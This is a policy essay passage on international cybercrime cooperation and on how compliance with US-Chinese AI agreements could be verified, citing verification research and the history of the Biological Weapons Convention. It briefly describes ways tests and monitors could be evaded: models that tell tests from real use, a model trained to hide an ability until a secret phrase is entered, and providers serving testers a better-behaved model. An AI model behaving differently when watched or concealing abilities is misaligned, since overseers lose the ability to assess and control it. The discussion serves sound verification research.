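The improvement didn't last. In November 2018, during the trade war, a senior NSA official said that China was well outside the limits of the accord. The following month American prosecutors charged two men with stealing business secrets for many years on behalf of the Ministry of State Security, which Beijing denied. The earlier restraint may have come from fear of sanctions, which would have weakened once Washington imposed tariffs anyway, or from the army's reorganisation, in which case the hacking would have returned when civilian spies took over the work. The accord may have led to a year or two of restraint, but there is no good evidence that it changed China's aims.

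### The American-Russian channel on ransomware

In May 2021 a ransomware attack by a Russian-speaking gang forced the operator of the Colonial Pipeline to shut it down, causing fuel shortages on the American east coast. Joe Biden raised ransomware with Vladimir Putin in Geneva that June, and the two governments set up a group of experts to discuss individual cases. In July another gang, REvil, attacked hundreds of businesses through a software supplier. Biden told Putin he expected Russia to act when Washington supplied enough information about who was responsible, even if the Russian state had not ordered the attack.

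For months little happened in public. Then, on 14 January 2022, Russia's security service announced it had raided 25 addresses at American request and detained 14 suspected members of REvil. An American official said one of them had been behind the Colonial Pipeline attack. The arrests showed that Russia could find suspected cybercriminals when it wanted to. But Russian troops were then massing on the Ukrainian border, and many observers suspected Russia was showing the United States what good relations could bring.

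Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February, and in April a Russian official said the United States had closed the channel. Russian prosecutors pursued the REvil case on lesser charges involving stolen payment cards. In October 2024 a court sentenced four of the men to four and a half to six years in prison. In 2025 it convicted four more and released them for time already served.

### Which promises survive a quarrel

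Compliance was easier to verify through the ransomware channel than under the 2015 accord. Washington could give Moscow a name and see whether the police arrested that person, but to check the accord's promise not to steal trade secrets, it had to count break-ins and guess at motives. The channel still collapsed sooner, and verification doesn't help much if the other side can stop keeping its promise whenever relations get worse.

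US-Chinese cooperation against drug crime has had the same weakness. Beijing suspended it in August 2022 because Nancy Pelosi had visited Taiwan, resumed it after the two countries' leaders met in November 2023, and by August 2026 was arresting suspects based on American information. Each arrest requires a new decision to help a rival, so cooperation is easy to withhold.

DNA screening and software repair are less vulnerable to a breakdown in relations. Once the law requires Chinese suppliers to screen and they have installed the software, they will probably keep screening during a crisis over Taiwan, because stopping would endanger China and require a deliberate change of policy. A patch also keeps protecting the computers that have it after the two governments stop speaking. The parts of this cooperation that need daily contact, such as warnings about refused buyers, would still be vulnerable.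 It therefore makes sense to put the lasting measures in place first, while relations are good enough to agree on them, and to treat arrests as a welcome addition.

### The UN convention on cybercrime

A treaty might make countries' help against criminals depend less on good relations between them. The UN General Assembly adopted the Convention against Cybercrime in December 2024. It requires members to outlaw acts such as breaking into computers, and to help one another collect electronic evidence. More than 70 signatories, including China, Russia, Britain and the European Union, signed it in Hanoi in October 2025. The United States did not sign there. The convention is open for signature until the end of 2026 and takes effect 90 days after the fortieth ratification.

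The United States belongs to an older agreement, the Budapest Convention of 2001, but neither China nor Russia has joined it. The UN treaty could therefore give Washington and Beijing a common legal procedure for a case like the hospital attack in the Philippines, if all three countries ratified it.

Human rights groups object that the treaty reaches far beyond hacking. Members can ask one another for electronic evidence of any "serious crime", meaning one with a maximum sentence of at least four years, and each government decides which acts carry such a sentence. A country that imprisons people that long for insulting its leader could ask for a critic's emails. A government can refuse if it believes the request is meant to punish someone for political opinions, or if the act is not a crime under its own law. These protections are useful in a country with independent courts, but two authoritarian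 governments could agree to ignore them. Security researchers also worry that prosecutors might treat honest testing as illegal access.

The treaty would do little to limit the supply of AI tools. It covers programs designed or adapted primarily for crime, with an exception for authorised testing. A general-purpose model falls outside that definition, and the developer of a tool like ARTEX could claim the exception. Someone who used either to rob a bank would be committing a crime under the treaty, but could be prosecuted only if the police found them and their government was willing to act.

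## How compliance could be checked

If the United States and China agreed on rules for releasing AI models, each government would want to know whether the other's developers had tested a model, whether the model in use was the one they tested, whether its safeguards were on, and whether the developers protected its weights from theft and reported serious incidents. A government can find out some of this by itself, but for the rest it needs access to places where its rival keeps commercial and military secrets. The table starts with the checks that need the least access.

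| What a government wants to know | How it could find out | What the rival must open |
|---|---|---|
| Whether an open-weight model is dangerous | Download it and test it | Nothing |
| Whether a hosted model's safeguards are on | Send it harmful requests through ordinary accounts | Nothing beyond normal customer access |
| Whether the developer tested a hosted model properly | Repeat the tests on a version without safeguards | The unprotected model |
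| Whether the tested model is the one in use | Compare the two | Records or equipment in the developer's data centres |
| Whether the weights are well guarded | Inspect the defences or try to break in | Details of those defences |
| Whether developers report every serious incident | Compare their reports with logs, victims' accounts and staff interviews | Internal records and employees |

Testing an open-weight model after its release can show that the developer broke a rule, and can deter future breaches, but it can't undo a breach that has already happened.

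Testing a hosted model through its public service is less reliable. Baker, Kulp and colleagues point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) that a dishonest provider might recognise testers by their questions or internet addresses and give them a better-behaved model. Testers also can't see services closed to the public. If a model does misbehave, they can't tell whether somebody trained its safeguards away or the safeguards were never good enough.

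Incident reporting is the hardest to check, because a government would have to establish that nothing was missing from the reports. Sometimes a victim reports the incident first, as Hugging Face did in July 2026. An incident with no outside victim could stay secret for as long as the staff kept quiet.

### A scheme for hosted models

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to test a secret model without exposing it. The process has five steps, starting with a declaration and ending with a right of challenge. For example, a Chinese developer that wants to offer a powerful model through its own service would follow these steps to satisfy the American government that the model passed the agreed tests. An American developer would do the same to satisfy Beijing.

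The developer begins by declaring the model, the filters around it and the data centres that will run it. This needs no new technology, and American companies already tell their own government about some unreleased models. The obvious way to cheat is to leave a model out. Satellites and spies can find a large data centre but can't reliably identify the models it runs.

Next, the developer commits to the weights by publishing their *cryptographic hash*, a short string of characters that a public formula computes from a file. One common formula, SHA-256, produces 64 characters from a file of any size, even a terabyte model. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single number in the file gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to recover the weights from the hash, or to construct two files that share a hash. The developer can therefore publish the hash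 while keeping the model secret. If the developer later produces a file with the same hash, everyone can be sure it is the original file.

Hashing is the most mature part of the scheme because software companies have used it for decades. But a hash doesn't show that a model is safe, and a developer could commit to a harmless decoy while customers use a different model. A hash also covers only the file it was computed from, so the developer would have to commit separately to the filters, which usually run as separate software. Every legitimate update changes the hash, so the two governments would need a rule about which updates require a new test.

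The developer then brings the weights to a data centre that neither government controls alone, where technicians confirm that the hash matches. Harack and colleagues suggest a building in a neutral country, with hardware that both sides have inspected and keep monitoring. In normal operation, nothing would enter or leave unless both sides agreed. Each side might also keep the right to erase or destroy the computers' memory if somebody attacked the building.

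The developer's weights and the American testers' questions must both stay secret in this test. Each side can inspect the testing program beforehand, and the computer then releases only the result. If people had to examine something sensitive, they might report only a yes or no for each judgement. Harack and colleagues mention signalling the answer with flags visible from outside the building. In the most extreme version, the assessors would live in isolation for years afterwards, which Harack and colleagues consider unworkable in most cases.

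Part of this already works on a small scale. The British AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined have demonstrated a test in which each party kept its data from the others. They used *confidential computing*, a feature of recent AI chips that lets a program process data without showing it to whoever operates the machine. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, thinks confidential computing is probably good enough for ordinary commercial models but would not rely on it if the United States or China tried hard to break it. Nobody has built the neutral data centre. Harack and colleagues say construction could start at once, but they know of no public solution to some of its security problems.

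Even a perfectly secure building would not make the tests reliable. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so tests could miss dangerous abilities. A developer could also train a model to hide an ability unless the user enters a secret phrase. The scheme would work better for hacking than for biology, because a sealed building suits automatic tests, such as attacks on a practice network, much better than a trial in which novices spend weeks in a laboratory.

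### Is the tested model the one in use?

After the test, the developer could run a different model in its own data centres. One way to detect this is to record a fingerprint of everything that enters and leaves the computers, then choose some requests at random and run them again on the model the developer committed to. If the answers differ by more than small numerical differences between machines can explain, the developer has used another model or changed this one.

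Rerunning a sample works well against a provider that switches models for many customers. If the provider uses an unapproved version for 1% of requests, verifiers who rerun 300 requests chosen at random have a 95% chance of including at least one that used it. But if the provider uses that version for only one request in a million, the chance falls to 0.03%. This weakness matters for misuse because a malicious actor may need only a few answers.

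Researchers are also trying to attach a proof to each answer showing which model produced it. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) reports that a full mathematical proof can take hundreds of seconds per question for a model with billions of parameters. The paper's method checks only a sample of the model's internal calculations, which cuts the time from minutes to milliseconds. It works only if models that behave differently also leave different traces in those calculations. A copy that differs from the original only in how often it refuses requests could be harder to distinguish from it than a completely different model.

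Recording the traffic requires equipment that both governments trust. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to do this without a processor that both sides trust. The method is meant to show whether a developer's declarations are accurate and complete, but not whether the declared activity is allowed. The chips could instead confirm which model they are running, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that the security cloud companies sell falls substantially short of what would withstand a state with physical access to the chips, though the gap is narrowing.

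The last step is a right to challenge. If American officials found evidence that the Chinese service was helping people build weapons, they could demand that the developer rerun particular requests in the neutral facility. A yearly limit on challenges would discourage governments from using them to gather secrets. Baker and colleagues note that an agreement could treat a refusal to cooperate as a breach in itself. Governments may still be reluctant to use such a right. No member of the Chemical Weapons Convention used its right to demand a short-notice inspection of another member in the treaty's first 25 years.

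Harack and colleagues judge that governments couldn't verify compliance with rules on data-centre computing today but could after five years of serious effort. They estimate that new equipment attached to networks might take only months to build, while new features inside chips would take years to reach enough machines. Baker and colleagues are also hopeful, but they expect that states will be able to get around the technical checks until researchers solve a long list of problems. The first agreements would therefore have to work without most of these checks.

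### Why checks on chips only partly help

Much of the research on verification concerns chips, because they are physical, countable and made by few companies. Baker and colleagues divide verification into four parts: confirming that developers report their computing accurately, that the reported work follows the rules, that known data centres are not used for unreported work, and that no large data centres are hidden. They describe six largely independent ways to do this. Three are technical: security features in chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power use. The others rely on whistleblowers, staff interviews and spying.

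These methods are designed for activity that occupies thousands of advanced chips for several months, as training a frontier model does. Misuse can require far less computing power. Someone who has downloaded a model can run it on a few rented machines. Removing its safeguards takes little computing power, and releasing the weights takes almost none. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that a frontier model may be dangerous even when run on a small scale. They think chip features and intercepted data might reveal small uses too, but sensors could miss them because they fall within the normal margin of error.

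Suppose the two governments banned specialised literature on pathogens from training data. Chip-based checks might confirm that a developer had followed the rule for 90% of a model's data, but not for all of it. The developer could also add the banned papers later, in a short training run that looked like background noise.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses the amount of computing in a model's main training run as a stand-in for danger, because safety itself is hard to define and verify. Measuring computing helps a government find out whether a rival is secretly building a more powerful model. It is much less useful for finding out who can use the model, so an agreement on misuse would also need checks on customers.

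If model weights appeared online anonymously, investigators could identify the model and its developer by comparing the weights' hash with those that developers had registered. A leaker could prevent a match by changing one number, but the altered weights would still closely resemble the originals, and the developer could let investigators compare the two files in the neutral facility. Neither comparison would show whether an employee, a thief or the government had leaked the weights.

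### How much a set of imperfect checks would catch

None of these checks has to be reliable by itself. As an invented example, suppose two governments run ten independent checks, each with a 20% chance of catching a breach. The chance that all ten miss it is 0.8<sup>10</sup>, or about 11%, so together they catch it about 89% of the time.

False alarms add up in the same way. If each check has a 1% chance of wrongly accusing an honest state, an honest state has a 9.6% chance of setting off at least one alarm. If one state in ten cheats, then in 1,000 cases the checks would flag about 89 of the 100 cheating states and about 86 of the 900 honest ones. Only about half of the flagged states would be cheating.

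It helps to count the alarms.

| Result of the ten checks | Cheating states | Honest states | Chance that the state is cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| No alarm | 11 | 814 | 1% |
| One alarm | 27 | 82 | 25% |
| Two or more alarms | 62 | 4 | 94% |

One alarm is enough reason to ask questions, and two or more are strong evidence of cheating, but a government that waited for two before acting would miss 38 of the 100 cheats. The response should therefore become tougher as the evidence grows. Baker and colleagues suggest starting with a request for an explanation, then a focused investigation, more intrusive checks, a temporary shutdown of particular computers and finally partial penalties. The two governments should agree on this order in advance and keep early questions private, since frequent public accusations might drive an honest state to leave the agreement.

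Reducing false alarms would also help. If each check wrongly flagged an honest state only 0.1% of the time, about 91% of alarms would come from cheating.

The 89% figure assumes that a cheating state has to get past all ten checks. Baker and colleagues warn that it will instead choose the least protected way to break the rules. If two of the ten checks looked for hidden data centres and the rest examined declared ones, a state that built a hidden centre would face only those two and have a 36% chance of being caught. Checks can also fail together, for instance if they all depend on the same compromised chip. Ten checks of one data centre are therefore much less useful than a few that cover different ways of cheating.

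Even a correct alarm wouldn't show that a government was responsible. A company might have broken the rule to save money, or a criminal might have stolen the weights. Baker and colleagues suggest judging governments partly by whether they report breaches on their own territory. If Beijing told Washington that it had discovered a company switching off its filters, this would count in Beijing's favour. If Washington found out first and Beijing had said nothing, Washington would have reason to be suspicious, although Beijing might not have known.

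### A treaty without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975, is the main example of a ban without inspections. A member that suspects another of violating it can complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused may have a veto. Members agreed in the 1980s to exchange information about their laboratories every year, but the exchange is not legally binding, and in recent years only about half have taken part.

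The Soviet Union helped to write the Biological Weapons Convention and was secretly breaking it by the time it took effect. In the early 1970s its leaders began a new weapons programme that grew to employ tens of thousands of people. Much of it was inside Biopreparat, an organisation that appeared to make medicines and vaccines. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Moscow blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found this plausible for years.

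Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the programme. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the military had caused the Sverdlovsk deaths. Russia, Britain and the United States then agreed to visit one another's sites, but the arrangement broke down within a few years, and the visitors never got into Russia's main military laboratories.

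This history gives some support to checks that rely on people. Pasechnik, a defector, revealed what satellites and diplomats had failed to establish, and Baker and colleagues think whistleblower programmes are closer to ready than any technical check. But he came forward only after the Soviet programme had been running for more than 15 years. A breach by an AI company might involve a dozen trusted engineers, so fewer people could reveal it.

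Negotiators began work on an inspection protocol in 1995. By 2001 they had a draft under which governments would declare certain laboratories and factories, accept visits to them, and allow investigations when another member suspected a breach. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001, and the talks collapsed.

American officials argued that inspectors would rarely catch cheating, because a laboratory can use the same equipment for vaccines and weapons and can clean up before a visit. They also feared that inspectors would learn the secrets of American drug companies and of the country's defences against biological attack. Supporters of the draft, including many European governments, replied that inspections could be useful even if they were not conclusive. A government that had to declare its sites and admit visitors would find it harder to cheat, and other members would have grounds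 for asking questions. They added that chemical companies already accepted inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

The Soviet case gives each side some support. Visitors would probably have noticed weapons factories with thousands of workers, but they could easily have missed a small team in an ordinary laboratory. Someone misusing an AI model is more like the small team, so the American objection applies more strongly to malicious actors than it did to the Soviet programme. The supporters' argument still holds for developers, which are large, few and already known to both governments.

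The last major attempt to give the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) a way of checking compliance failed in 2001, according to Georgetown Security Studies Review. In 2022, members set up a working group on seven topics, including compliance and verification (CBW Events, *The Sixth Session of the BWC Working Group*, 2025). Its mandate includes "possible legally-binding measures" (United Nations, 2026).

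### Trump's proposal for an AI verification system

In September 2025 Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an international effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention by "pioneering an AI verification ...". The Carnegie Endowment, which quotes the statement, considered it a meaningful opportunity for those who want to strengthen the treaty. The following month, Lentzos (2025) told a UN committee in *Statement on Biological Weapons* that renewed attention to verification, including with AI, was a chance to modernise it.

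Inspectors would have to read a large amount of material, and Georgetown Security Studies Review suggests that AI could analyse it faster than people can. It might compare a country's declarations with satellite images and the country's scientific papers and equipment purchases, then point out contradictions. But it could only analyse what governments supplied or others could observe, and many governments don't submit even the annual declarations.

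False alarms would also be a severe problem for the system. Suppose it examined 10,000 laboratories, one of which was making weapons. If it detected 90% of illegal laboratories and wrongly flagged 1% of legal ones, it would flag about 100 legal laboratories and have a 90% chance of flagging the illegal one. These results could still help decide where to send inspectors, but the convention has no inspectors.

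Trump's promise of a system "that everyone can trust" raises the same difficulty as a neutral data centre. China and Russia would have little reason to accept the findings of a model that an American company had built and the American government controlled. They would want to examine the model and the data it used, and test it on cases where they knew the answer. A system that analysed information about their secret laboratories would be harder to open to other members than one that analysed only public information.

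There is little public sign of progress. The Trench's *a very thin gruel indeed*, a sceptical commentary on the proposal, says that a serious initiative would have produced a concept note, a working paper or an official explanation. The author waited to comment until the treaty's annual meeting in December 2025, which lasted only one day because Russia blocked its agenda.

The wider negotiations have not yet produced a result. The working group ended its August 2026 session with a brief procedural report and a draft still under revision (CBW Events, *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections*, 2026). It had until December to finish, and CBW Events' *Picking up pace at the Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reported that much remained to be done.

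The White House also has fewer people to pursue the idea. Its biosecurity team had about 30 people at the end of Joe Biden's term, but at times under Trump nobody there worked only on biosecurity, according to a *Washington Post* article summarised in UNN's *The Trump administration fears that AI could facilitate the creation of biological*. By August 2026 a small group was doing the work, including a junior researcher without access to classified information and a part-time employee of RAND. The administration had become more worried about AI and biology by then, and OpenAI had briefed it on the threat. But such a small group would struggle to design a verification system and persuade nearly 190 countries to accept it.

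### Agreements that need little checking

Harack and colleagues point out that no arms control treaty has ever been perfectly verifiable. How much checking an agreement needs depends partly on how much a government could gain by secretly breaking it, and that gain is small for several measures against misuse.

The two governments could promise now that public chat models will refuse to help with biological weapons, and they could check this roughly without a neutral data centre. A state that wanted such help for its own scientists could use a private version without safeguards, so it would gain nothing by letting the public model help strangers. A company might weaken the filters to save some money or annoy fewer customers, but testers with ordinary accounts could often notice.

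Breaking a limit on open release could bring much larger commercial gains, but the breach would be public, so the governments would need a way to punish it more than a way to detect it. Intrusive verification is most necessary where a secret breach would bring a real advantage. That would be the case if the governments agreed to limit the hacking models their own intelligence services use, but an agreement about third parties can leave those models out.

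Shared warnings and technical exchanges also need little verification, since a government can stop taking part if it receives nothing useful in return. The same is true of Qi Haotian's proposal, in his reply to Chan, that both countries adopt basic safeguards in parallel, because each would reduce the danger to its own population even if the other did less than it promised. In the same exchange, Michael O'Hanlon mentions "societal verification" of leading scientists' work, which generally means relying on colleagues and the public to notice and report wrongdoing. This requires few resources, but it works only where people can report safely.

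The Biological Weapons Convention shows the danger of assuming that the other side sees no gain in cheating. The United States gave up its own biological weapons in 1969, partly because officials thought they had little military value, and this made it easier to accept a treaty without inspections. Soviet leaders saw more value in the weapons, but they wanted them for their own forces, and there is no sign that they wanted private citizens to have them. They would have found it much easier to honor a promise to keep such weapons from terrorists.
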